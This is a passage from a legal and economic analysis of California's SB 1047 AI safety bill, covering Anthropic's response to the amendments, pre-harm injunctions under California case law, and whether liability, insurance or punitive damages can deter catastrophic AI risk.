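Russell Wald, the deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and still opposed the bill. He thought they pleased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. His objection differs from TechCrunch's but doesn't contradict it, because an amendment can weaken the state's power over a large developer and still leave an academic worried about whether powerful models will remain freely available.

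In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed the benefits likely outweighed the costs, though it was not certain, and it thought companies like itself could manage compliance. It welcomed the duty to adopt a protocol and be honest about it. The state would usually be unable to seek the main penalty for breaking that duty until harm had occurred. Anthropic did not object to this, although its July letter had left room for enforcing the duty before harm.

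"Halfway" fairly describes the list of requests as a whole, but the result was uneven. The legislature had mostly gone beyond Anthropic's position on the main penalty, but the company still saw some risk of pre-harm enforcement through audits. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with every duty, including the vague duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic feared that the agency might use the audits to dictate safety practices indirectly. It thought this probably would not happen, but found the wording ambiguous.

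A critical audit report could not have led to the main penalty by itself, because the state would still have needed to show harm or an imminent risk. But it could have supported a request for an injunction, which the attorney general could still seek to enforce any part of the bill before any harm had occurred. Anthropic was also uneasy about this power, which it considered much narrower than the earlier enforcement power but "still a vector for overreach".

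## Court orders to stop unsafe conduct before harm

The California Legislature's final bill would have let the attorney general sue for "injunctive or declaratory relief" over any violation of the act, whether or not the violation had caused harm. This power had made Anthropic uneasy. Declaratory relief is a court's ruling on what the law requires, without an order to act on it. Such a ruling could have settled, for example, whether a particular model was a covered model.

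The power covered the whole act, so the state could have asked for an order over a failure to publish a protocol as well as a dangerous release. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* and some press reports overlooked this power when they claimed that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

### From evidence to an order

Suppose an employee tells the attorney general that a developer will release a covered model next week without the tests its protocol requires. The state would compare the employee's documents with the protocol and file a civil action.

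With only a week left, the state would probably ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts until a judge can hold a proper hearing. To get the order before the other side has had notice, the state has to explain why it can't wait. In 1977 a district attorney in Tulare County asked for such an order against a private airport that had no permit. The judge refused because the county had not alleged or proved any injury that would happen before the hearing (Franson, 1979, *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc*). The release of an untested model is a stronger reason for urgency than an airport without a permit, especially if anyone will be able to download the weights, but a late audit report is a weaker one.

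The next step is a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. In an ordinary case, the judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how much harm granting or denying the order would cause each side in the meantime. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weak showing on the other. The California Court of Appeal called this a "sliding scale" in *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2020).

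At trial, the state would have to prove the violation, not just show that it would probably win. If the state proved it, and the developer seemed likely to continue or repeat the violation, the judge could issue a final injunction.

Disobeying any of these orders is contempt of court. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally limits the punishment for each act of contempt to a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. But if someone refuses to do what an order requires, a judge can jail that person until they comply. Executives would presumably worry about that more than about the fine.

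### The irreparable injury test

Calvin called California's requirement of irreparable injury, meaning injury that money can't put right afterwards, "high but reachable when truly necessary". If he was right that courts always apply this requirement, removing the bill's own harm condition for injunctions made little difference.

His description fits many private lawsuits, but the California Supreme Court had adopted a different rule for public bodies that sue under a law specifically allowing injunctions. Chief Justice Bird set out the rule for a unanimous court in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983).

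IT Corporation ran a hazardous waste site at Superstition Hills. Imperial County believed the site's permit covered only waste from the geothermal and pesticide industries, but the county's planning director found that about 66 percent of the waste over two months came from other sources. The county won a preliminary injunction against the unauthorized waste. The company appealed because the trial judge had not weighed the hardship to each side, and the county replied that it did not need to show actual harm.

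The Supreme Court accepted part of each argument. Under its test:

1. The public body has to show a reasonable probability that it will win at trial.
2. The judge then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can answer by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If the defendant shows this, the judge compares the actual harm to each side and considers how certain the outcome of the trial is.

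Bird reasoned that when a legislature bans an activity, it has already decided the activity is against the public interest. If it also authorizes injunctions, it has decided that the activity does significant harm and that an injunction may be the best protection. IT Corporation lost: the order would cost it a lot of revenue, but the court did not consider that harm grave or irreparable because the company could still accept the permitted kinds of waste.

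In 2020 the attorney general and three city attorneys relied on this rule against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Assembly Bill 5, a state law, let them seek injunctions against companies that wrongly classified employees as independent contractors. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020), the judge called the usual requirements "relaxed" for a government plaintiff in this position. He treated the high expense of restructuring the companies as the cost of obeying the law. The California Court of Appeal upheld the injunction.

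SB 1047 also authorized injunctions, so the attorney general could have asked for the same presumption. To get a preliminary injunction, the state would have had to show that it would probably prove a violation, and the developer would then have had to show grave or irreparable harm. The amendment brought the bill closer to existing California law, but that law was more favorable to the state than Calvin suggested.

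A developer could have argued that the presumption did not fit SB 1047, because the bill authorized injunctions for everything from late paperwork to a dangerous release, whereas Assembly Bill 5 authorized them to stop one specific practice. The legislature is unlikely to have thought that every late filing did significant public harm. A judge might have accepted this argument for trivial violations, though the Supreme Court's test is only whether the law specifically provides for injunctions.

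Even without the presumption, withholding information can count as harm. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of projects. In a CEQA case, the California Court of Appeal (2023) sent the matter back to a trial judge who had refused an injunction without weighing the harm to the public's interest in informed decision-making. CEQA Developments, a legal blog, explained that such harm could justify a preliminary injunction even without environmental damage, but that the court declined to presume it usually would. By analogy, the attorney general could have argued that a developer that kept its protocol secret was already harming the public, whether or not its model was dangerous.

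### Easy and difficult orders

Uber and Lyft argued that the presumption should apply only to orders that forbid something, and that the order they faced would require them to rebuild their businesses. The California Court of Appeal applied the presumption anyway, but accepted that courts look more closely at pretrial orders that require action. Under SB 1047, an order to postpone a release would therefore have been easier to get than an order to withdraw a model that customers already relied on.

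The attorney general would have had a good chance of getting an order against a developer that skipped its annual audit, because having to hire an auditor would not gravely harm the developer. For violations like this, injunctions would have partly made up for the lost penalty.

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a harder case. The state would have had to show that it would probably prove the risk unreasonable. If the model earned most of the developer's revenue, the developer could have shown that withdrawing it would cause the company grave harm. The judge would then have compared the actual harms, and the state would have needed convincing evidence of the danger. A narrower order, such as one blocking the dangerous uses until trial, would have been easier to defend, just as Imperial County's case was stronger because IT Corporation could stay open.

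### Anthropic's worry and the sponsors' answer

In its August letter, Anthropic did not describe the overreach it feared from injunctions, but its July letter gives a better idea. There, Anthropic argued that the state might be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes, and said that applying its own safety policy to a product launch for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities. An attorney general might have decided that a developer's tests fell short of reasonable care and asked a judge to require different ones. Such an injunction would be more intrusive than a penalty, because a developer can pay a penalty and still choose its own tests.

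Under *IT Corp.*, the state would not have had to prove irreparable injury at the outset, which weakens the sponsors' answer that the bar was high. A better answer would have been that the attorney general still had to persuade a judge that a violation was likely, which is difficult when the duty is as vague as reasonable care and nothing has gone wrong.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about the Uber case. It called the order an "extraordinary injunction" because it required the companies to reclassify many drivers under a law that no longer applied to them. Voters had approved Proposition 22, which made the drivers independent contractors, in November 2020, less than two weeks after the appeal ruling. The case gives Anthropic's worry some support, because a judge ordered two large companies to change how they operated before any trial. But the Court of Appeal had suspended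 the order during the appeal, so it had not taken effect by the time of the vote.

### How the state would have learned of a violation

To stop a violation before it hurt anyone, the attorney general would have had to learn of it. The final bill provided for several sources of information.

| Source | What the attorney general would have received | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | A redacted copy, and the full text on request | Whether the developer was following it; recent changes, which the developer had 30 days to send |
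| Compliance statement | The developer's own assessment of possible critical harms and of how its protocol might fail, within 30 days after first release and then every year | Problems before release; anything the signing officer did not know |
| Audit report | A redacted copy every year from 2026, and the full text on request | Violations since the last audit; anything the auditor overlooked |
| Incident report | A report within 72 hours of the developer learning of a safety incident | Incidents the developer had not noticed; violations that were not incidents |
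| Whistleblowers | Information from staff at any time | Problems that nobody inside had recognized or was willing to report |

The worst gap was just before a release. The developer needed a protocol before it started training, but it did not have to tell the state that a release was coming, and it could submit its compliance statement a month afterwards. Unless an employee spoke up, the attorney general might have had only a public announcement and a redacted plan to rely on.

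The bill also left a gap in the attorney general's access to test results. Developers had to keep detailed records of their tests, but the bill expressly gave the office access only to the full protocol and the full audit report. To see the test records, the office would have had to use its general investigative powers or demand them during a lawsuit.

The duty to report incidents also depended on the developer's judgment, because an incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. A skipped test would probably not have qualified. The duty covered the model and the copies that the developer controlled, so it is doubtful whether a developer had to report misuse of a copy that someone else had downloaded. Anthropic objected that the 72-hour deadline was so short that it would distract the people responding to the incident. A report written that quickly might also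 have been too incomplete to support a request for an injunction.

SB 1047's whistleblower rules protected contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees, and they covered warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law. But an injunction required a violation of the act. If an employee reported a dangerous model that had cost too little to train to be a covered model, the attorney general would have learned of the danger but would have had no power under the act to stop it. Anthropic had wanted narrower whistleblower rules because it feared that spurious complaints would leak companies' intellectual property.

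A developer might also have kept quiet about having a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to keep records of customers who bought enough computing power to train one, and the attorney general could have requested those records. But a company that trained its model in its own data center would have had no outside supplier whose records could reveal it.

### Released weights, slow courts and technical evidence

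An injunction can stop a company from offering a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the AI blogger Zvi noted that the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control. This allowed developers of open models to comply, he wrote, but could be a serious problem if a released model ever needed to be shut down. For an open model, the state would have had to obtain its order before the release, when it would have known least. Similarly, if weights were stolen, a judge could order better security but could not undo the theft.

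Courts can also be slow. Imperial County asked for an injunction in February 1981 and got one in August, after hearings on nine days. When the Supreme Court ruled in November 1983, the case had still not gone to trial. California's case against Uber and Lyft moved faster at first. The state sued on 5 May 2020, asked for a preliminary injunction on 25 June and won it on 10 August, but ten days later the Court of Appeal suspended it. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2021, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court won't disturb preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft* (2021). The state's claims were still in the courts in 2023, as the California Court of Appeal's *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* shows.

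A court can issue a temporary restraining order in days instead of months, but the judge has to decide with less evidence. That would have been a particular problem in a dispute over what a model could do, because developers would usually have had more data about their own models than the state had, and could have hired well-qualified experts to interpret it.

Uber and Lyft similarly submitted evidence from professors of business and economics, who described the companies as platforms connecting drivers with riders. The legal question was whether driving was part of the companies' usual business, so the judges did not need to settle the economics of platforms. Whether a developer had skipped a test would have been a similarly manageable question under SB 1047. But a judge would have had to choose between the experts to decide whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone make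 a weapon.

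## Whether penalties after harm can deter a catastrophe

Much of the appeal of the approach Anthropic proposed in July 2024 was that judges would rule only after a disaster, so they would not have to predict one. A developer would have shared liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Anthropic agreed with the bill's supporters that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, but it wanted most of those incentives to come from liability.

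Anthropic argued that liability rewards developers for preventing a catastrophe rather than for writing a plan that pleases an official. It added that developers know their own models best and can change their methods as they learn, while a regulation may stay wrong for years. It also thought the approach should appeal to honest skeptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in, though "at their own peril".

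In the letter, Anthropic also explained why a developer should be liable for an attack that somebody else carried out. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the laptop's manufacturer is not liable, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. Anthropic argued that AI is different, since developers can in principle train a model to refuse to help. It saw the bill mostly as a way to strengthen and clarify existing injury law on this point.

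All of this assumes that the threat of paying later is big enough to change what a developer does now.

### A developer's calculation

In the simplest economic model, a company compares the cost of a precaution with the liability it expects to avoid. It takes the precaution if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*L*, *W*)

The precaution costs *c*, the chance of a catastrophe is *p*₀ without it and *p*₁ with it, *L* is the harm, and *W* is the most the company can lose. The last term is the smaller of *L* and *W* because a company can't pay more than it has.

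Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on better safeguards that would cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities.) The expected harm would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, so the safeguards would be worth $4 billion to society. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $500 million to $100 million, a saving of $400 million for safeguards that cost $1 billion. Liability would make the safeguards worth buying for the developer only if it had more than $125 billion to lose.

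A developer worth $1 trillion, facing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, would buy the same safeguards because they would save it an expected $8 billion. But it would still refuse a precaution that had the same effect and cost $20 billion, such as a long delay to a profitable release, even though the benefit to society would be $80 billion. The developer is 20 times as rich as in the first example, but the harm is also 20 times as large, so the developer still counts only a tenth of the benefit.

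Even $1 trillion overstates the loss that liability adds. A company's valuation mostly reflects its expected future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy many of those even without a lawsuit, because customers would leave and governments might shut the company down. If $900 billion of the value would disappear anyway, liability puts only the remaining $100 billion at stake, and the threat of a lawsuit adds $800 million to the developer's incentive to take care. That alone wouldn't justify the cost of the safeguards, which the developer in this example buys mainly because a catastrophe would ruin its business.

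The civil penalty in SB 1047 would have added almost nothing to this calculation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $20 million, so cutting the chance of paying it by 0.8 percentage points would have been worth $160,000 to the developer. Any serious deterrent after a catastrophe would have had to come from damages, which the California Legislature did not cap. The final bill left other laws in place, so injured people could still have brought their own claims.

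### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) by Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. A person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell applied the same logic to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility may build the plant anyway because it can lose only its $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

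The formula above describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts would treat the $1 billion safeguards as proper care, a developer that buys them owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. Buying them then cuts its chance of being ruined by liability by the full 1 percentage point, instead of 0.8 points, so it buys them if it has more than $100 billion to lose, instead of $125 billion.

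Most of the duties in SB 1047 used a standard of reasonable care, so this lower figure applies to the bill. It doesn't help the developer worth $50 billion, for which the safeguards are now worth $500 million. The figure also depends on courts being able to tell whether a developer took proper care. If they often get this wrong, a careful developer still faces some risk of liability and gains less by being careful.

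Under a negligence rule, the careful developer pays nothing for the remaining 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to build the model.

Two of the remedies Shavell considered do not depend on how much money a company has. Criminal penalties can deter people who have nothing left to lose financially, because they fear prison. SB 1047 had lost its only criminal sanction in August, at Anthropic's request. Direct safety rules can also help, because a company can usually afford the fine for breaking a rule when no harm has yet occurred. Shavell cautioned that such rules work only as well as the regulator is able to write them, and Anthropic raised the same objection.

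### Causes that nobody can prove

A developer that can afford to pay damages may still expect not to if it thinks it won't be caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan pointed out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had often treated defendants who cannot pay and defendants who are never caught as the same problem, and they proposed treating the two separately.

Consider a developer worth $200 billion. Safeguards would cut its expected damages by $1.6 billion, which is more than they cost, so it buys them. If victims had only an even chance of proving that its model caused the catastrophe, the saving would fall to $800 million, which is less than the safeguards cost, and the developer would not buy them. When a company can afford to pay more, courts can correct for this by doubling the damages in the cases that victims win. Doubling would achieve nothing here because the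 developer already stands to lose everything it has.

Asbestos litigation shows how hard it can be to prove what caused an injury. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) examined the claims against the Johns-Manville Corporation over asbestos-related disease and described several reasons for this difficulty. The illness appears long after exposure and only in some of the people exposed, it may show up only as a higher risk of a disease that has other causes, and the victims are scattered. Calhoun and Hiller concluded that powerful companies with money to pay, such as Johns-Manville, could postpone liability and sometimes escape it.

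An AI catastrophe might be sudden, which would remove the delay, but other obstacles would remain. An attacker might use several companies' models along with a textbook, or run a downloaded copy on a private computer and then destroy it. Investigators would have to work out which model's help mattered. The developer would argue that the attacker could have succeeded without that help, and under SB 1047 that would often have been a good defense.

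SB 1047's duty to make critical harms traceable would have helped with a model run on the developer's own servers, where the company can record what users ask. For a downloaded copy, there may be no such records. A careless developer would also have had a reason to keep poor records, because good ones would have helped victims sue it, and the bill's main penalties for poor ones would not have applied unless a catastrophe occurred.

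### Managers who discount or disbelieve the danger

The probabilities in the formula are those the company's managers believe. A developer rich enough to pay the full $500 billion should value the safeguards at $4 billion. But if its managers think the danger is a tenth as likely as it really is, they value the safeguards at $400 million and don't buy them, just as they would if they judged the danger correctly but the company had only $50 billion.

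Anthropic's remark about skeptics is weak on this point because a skeptic who takes the risk endangers everyone the catastrophe would hurt, as well as the company. Liability has the least influence on the developers who most need it, because a developer who sincerely believes a disaster cannot happen will not pay to avoid being sued for one. A skeptic might be right, in which case the state would waste money by forcing the precaution. But deterrence lets every developer, even the most mistaken, judge the risk for itself.

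Delay weakens the threat further. If the catastrophe would come ten years from now and managers discount future losses by 20 percent a year, the $4 billion is equivalent to about $650 million today. That rate could be reasonable for a young technology company whose investors want rapid growth. Managers may also expect to have sold their shares and left by then, and so ignore even more of the loss.

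The effects of these problems multiply. The $50 billion developer valued the safeguards at $400 million. If its managers also expect a 50% chance that nobody could prove the cause, and think the danger is a tenth of its true size, they would value the safeguards at $20 million, even though the safeguards are still worth $4 billion to everyone else.

### Catastrophes too large for a court

A company's expected payment rises with the harm until it equals everything the company has, and then stays there. For the very worst outcomes, the payment falls to zero, because a catastrophe that killed most people or destroyed the state's ability to run courts would leave nobody to bring a claim or enforce a judgment.

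The developer's staff would presumably die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any statute could. But this motivates only people who believe in the danger, and they least need a law to persuade them. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at zero will not fear dying in one, and liability cannot make up for that lack of fear.

SB 1047's critical harms began at $500 million, far below this level. A developer worth $50 billion could pay the damages from a $500 million cyberattack a hundred times over. For harms of that size, Anthropic's case is much stronger, and the main doubts are about proof and what managers believe. The judgment-proof problem becomes severe only for the largest catastrophes.

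### Hazardous work and small companies

There has been no AI catastrophe to show how developers respond to liability, but economists have studied other dangerous industries. One of their main concerns is that liability may change who does the dangerous work instead of making it safer.

The best-known case involves the pesticide Kepone. In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that Kepone dust covered the factory floor, emissions sometimes stopped traffic in the neighborhood, and both companies were illegally discharging the chemical into the James River. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

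Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked across the American economy for evidence that companies avoid liability by handing dangerous stages of production to smaller firms, which may no longer exist when workers fall ill. They reasoned that large damages give companies a strong motive to avoid paying, and that a long gap between exposure and disease gives them many opportunities. They tested this by running regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when American liability law changed rapidly. In a version published as a book chapter, they linked the changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

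*Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, supports the same account. It examined industries where employees work with hazardous materials. Where companies faced lawsuits over this exposure, they were less likely to keep all stages of production in-house, and small firms took on more of it.

However, the entry of small firms is only indirect evidence of evasion. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows mathematically that stricter liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay in full. This can happen when harm rises faster than output, so that one large factory does more damage than two half its size. Heavier liability then makes large factories relatively expensive, so existing companies shrink and new ones enter to fill the gap. In Hamilton's model, the new firms are not evading liability, and the result is efficient.

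The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that evasion is rare. Hamilton proved that an innocent explanation was possible but did not test which explanation fitted the data better.

Alberini and Austin studied the question using chemical spills reported to the EPA. American states have their own laws for cleaning up contaminated sites, and some make polluters strictly liable while others require proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. They compared the severity of spills in those years across states and over time.

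Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less serious once they modeled each state's decision to adopt it. A simple comparison did not show this effect, because states with worse spills were more likely to adopt the law. This is the best evidence here for Anthropic's side, because companies took more care when they expected to pay. The result depends on whether Alberini and Austin modeled the states' decisions correctly.

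They also found signs that companies were leaving riskier processes to smaller firms, and thought the practice was widespread. The abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious, reporting that small firms may have specialized in riskier production but that liability had not necessarily increased their number. Both claims can be true, since existing small firms can take on more dangerous work without new ones entering.

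More recent evidence comes from oil and gas wells, which owners have to plug (seal) when production ends, typically at a cost of $20,000 to $180,000 each. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied whether companies sell old wells to avoid this cost, using records on hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), which summarizes their work, about 8 percent of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells tend to go to smaller companies. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

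Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production. The wells that owners sell may also differ from the ones they keep. But an unplugged well that produces nothing is what one would expect to see if the seller had passed the cleanup bill to a buyer who could not pay it.

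Shifting dangerous work to a small company would be harder with frontier AI. Two former employees cannot train a covered model in a converted factory, because the computing power alone costs more than $100 million. A small company could more easily take on dangerous work that comes after training, such as adapting a model for laboratory work or running it with fewer safeguards. SB 1047 limited this by treating the original developer as responsible for copies and lightly modified versions. But a company that spent more than $10 million on enough further training became the developer of a new covered model, and it might have had few assets left after paying for the training.

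### The Texas insurance requirement

Governments can require companies to buy insurance against harm they could not pay for themselves. In June 2001, Texas passed a similar requirement for oil and gas producers. Each had to post a bond or an equivalent guarantee, so that somebody else would pay for environmental damage if the producer went bankrupt. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how much bankruptcy had been protecting careless producers.

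The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual license, in a month the state had already assigned. During the following year, some companies therefore had bonds while otherwise similar ones did not yet need them, and Boomhower compared the output of the two groups. For most other outcomes, he compared Texas before and after the change, then checked the main results against Louisiana, which had not changed its rules. The table gives figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

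| Outcome | Change in Texas | Change compared with Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Up about 5 to 7 percentage points | Up 7.5 percentage points |
| Wells that departing producers left unplugged, per lease | Down 65 percent | No directly comparable figure |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent | Down 51 percent |
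| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 23 percent | No figure |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80 percent of producers | Down about 5 percent | Down 7 percent, but too uncertain to rule out no change |

The exits were concentrated among the smallest companies. In the smallest fifth, the share that left rose from 16.5 percent in the year before the rule to 28.3 percent in the year it took effect. In the largest fifth, it stayed at about 7 percent. Departing companies left behind about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards.

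The figures for blowouts and rule violations are less reliable because Boomhower counted the change from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, so some of the improvement came before any company needed a bond. Companies may have prepared early, but something else might have changed that summer. Boomhower reviewed the other Texas oil and gas rules of those two years and found them mostly procedural. The fall in blowouts was also smaller in the comparison with Louisiana. Even so, an effect of 51 percent would be very large for a rule that did not specify how to drill.

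The requirement worked partly by changing which companies drilled. Insurers based premiums on a company's finances and safety record, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explained, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production. In UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, Boomhower called such requirements an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries generally.

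### Insurance for AI developers

SB 1047 did not require insurance, and the model suggests that developers would have bought too little of it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Full cover for the $500 billion catastrophe would cost the developer with $50 billion at least $5 billion, while its expected loss without insurance would be $500 million.

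Compulsory insurance would make the developer take the rest of the harm into account, but only if the insurer could check its precautions. A fair premium for full cover would be $5 billion without the safeguards and $1 billion with them. The developer would then spend $1 billion on safeguards to save $4 billion in premiums, and that saving equals the safeguards' benefit to society. If the insurer could not tell whether the safeguards were in place, it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the developer would save nothing by buying them.

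Compulsory insurance can weaken precautions. Shavell gave the example of a utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them badly, because the insurer would pay for an accident. Without the policy, the utility would at least have its own $200 million at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again concluded that insurance requirements tend to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and weaken them when they cannot.

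AI developers fall somewhere between these cases. An inspector could verify that a company keeps its model weights on isolated machines, or that it ran the tests it promised to run. It is much harder to verify that the tests would have caught a dangerous ability, or that a model will behave in use as it did in the laboratory. An insurer that rewarded only what it could easily check might pay developers to do visible things. Texas insurers could also set prices using decades of accidents and cleanup bills, while an AI insurer would have to guess the chance of something that has never happened.

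The size of the policy is another problem. An insurer that promises $500 billion needs to have $500 billion, or it too is judgment-proof. A catastrophe of that size would probably also cause claims on its other policies and reduce the value of its investments just when it had to pay.

Insurance may not need to cover the full loss, though. If the law required $100 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $50 billion, and the insurer could check for the safeguards, the safeguards would cut the premium by $800 million and the developer's own expected loss by $400 million. The total saving of $1.2 billion would be just enough to justify buying them. A more expensive precaution would need a larger policy, and for a $10 trillion catastrophe, even the largest policy available might make little difference.

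Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance also keeps some of them out. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule that its owner must have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the risk they create. An insurance requirement is easier to meet than an asset requirement, because the owner has to pay only the premium. But a premium of $1 billion would still exclude most AI start-ups, including careful ones.

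In Texas, larger companies that could afford to clean up any damage they caused were ready to take over the wells. No company is large enough to pay for the worst AI catastrophes. Insurance might move dangerous work from a careless developer to a careful one, which would be useful, but the careful developer still could not pay for a catastrophe.

### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages to the victims' ordinary compensation. The punitive damages would make the developer pay for the uninsurable risk it took, meaning the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate.

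The $50 billion developer shows how this could work. Without the safeguards, it imposes a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion loss, of which it could pay only $50 billion. It therefore ignores $4.5 billion in expected harm, which is 1 percent of the unpaid $450 billion. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident. If a court would add $45 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the expected payment is also $4.5 billion. If the safeguards reduce both dangers by four-fifths, they save the developer about $3.6 billion in expected punitive damages and $400 million in expected liability for the catastrophe. Together these equal the $4 billion that the safeguards are worth to society.

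This approach is appealing because the developer pays while it still has money and the courts still work. But it depends heavily on the smaller accident being much more likely than the catastrophe. If the accident is ten times as likely, the necessary award just fits within the developer's $50 billion. If it is only twice as likely, the award would have to be $225 billion, which the developer again could not pay in full. If the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages.

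The accidents also have to come from the same weakness as the catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer might find a cheap way to stop the visible accidents and avoid most of the punitive damages without making a disaster any less likely. Weil wanted the punitive damages to depend on how closely an accident was connected to the uninsurable risk. That is sensible, but the connection would be hard for a jury to judge.

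To set the amount, a court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that did not happen. Anthropic had wanted to avoid such judgments by waiting for real harm. Weil's proposal at least gives the court an actual accident to examine, which is better evidence than an untested prediction. Experts could still disagree by a factor of a hundred about how close the accident came to a catastrophe.

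Existing law is a further obstacle. The final version of SB 1047 allowed punitive damages only under the usual section of California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. A developer that knew about a serious danger and ignored it might meet that standard, but one that was merely careless would not. The U.S. Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of $45 billion on top of $100 million in compensation would be 450 times as large. The Court has sometimes let judges consider the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did, which leaves some room for Weil's idea, but probably not enough for an award that large.

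The amended penalty in SB 1047 slightly resembled this scheme, because a small injury could trigger a penalty for breaking a duty meant to prevent disasters. But its maximum depended on the cost of computing power rather than the danger. At $20 million, it was less than 1/2,000 of the punitive damages in the example.

### Companies arranged to avoid liability

A large company can make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. The final version of SB 1047 kept the clause that treated affiliated companies as one if they had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability. It also canceled contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its users in exchange for access to the model.

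The clause could have worked very well where it applied. If the $50 billion developer were a subsidiary of a $2 trillion company, the amount at stake would rise from $50 billion to the full $500 billion. The group would then value the safeguards at $4 billion and buy them.

Proving that the clause applied would have been difficult. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax reasons, to attract investors, or because they bought an existing business, and any of these could be a reasonable explanation. The bill also did not define "affiliated". A technology company that had invested billions in a developer and supplied its computing power, but did not control it, would have argued that the two were not affiliated. Allied Chemical could have made the same argument about Life Sciences Products, which belonged to its former employees.

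The clause also could not make a corporate group pay more than it had. A stand-alone developer worth $50 billion has no richer parent whose assets a court could reach, and there is nothing improper about its size.

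## Whether the state can judge safety before harm occurs

Enforcement before harm largely avoids the problem of developers that can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but it requires someone to decide which precautions are necessary before a disaster has shown which ones are. Critics of SB 1047 doubted that anyone knew enough about AI safety to decide this, and some did not trust state officials to make the decision.

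### Rules for an unsettled field

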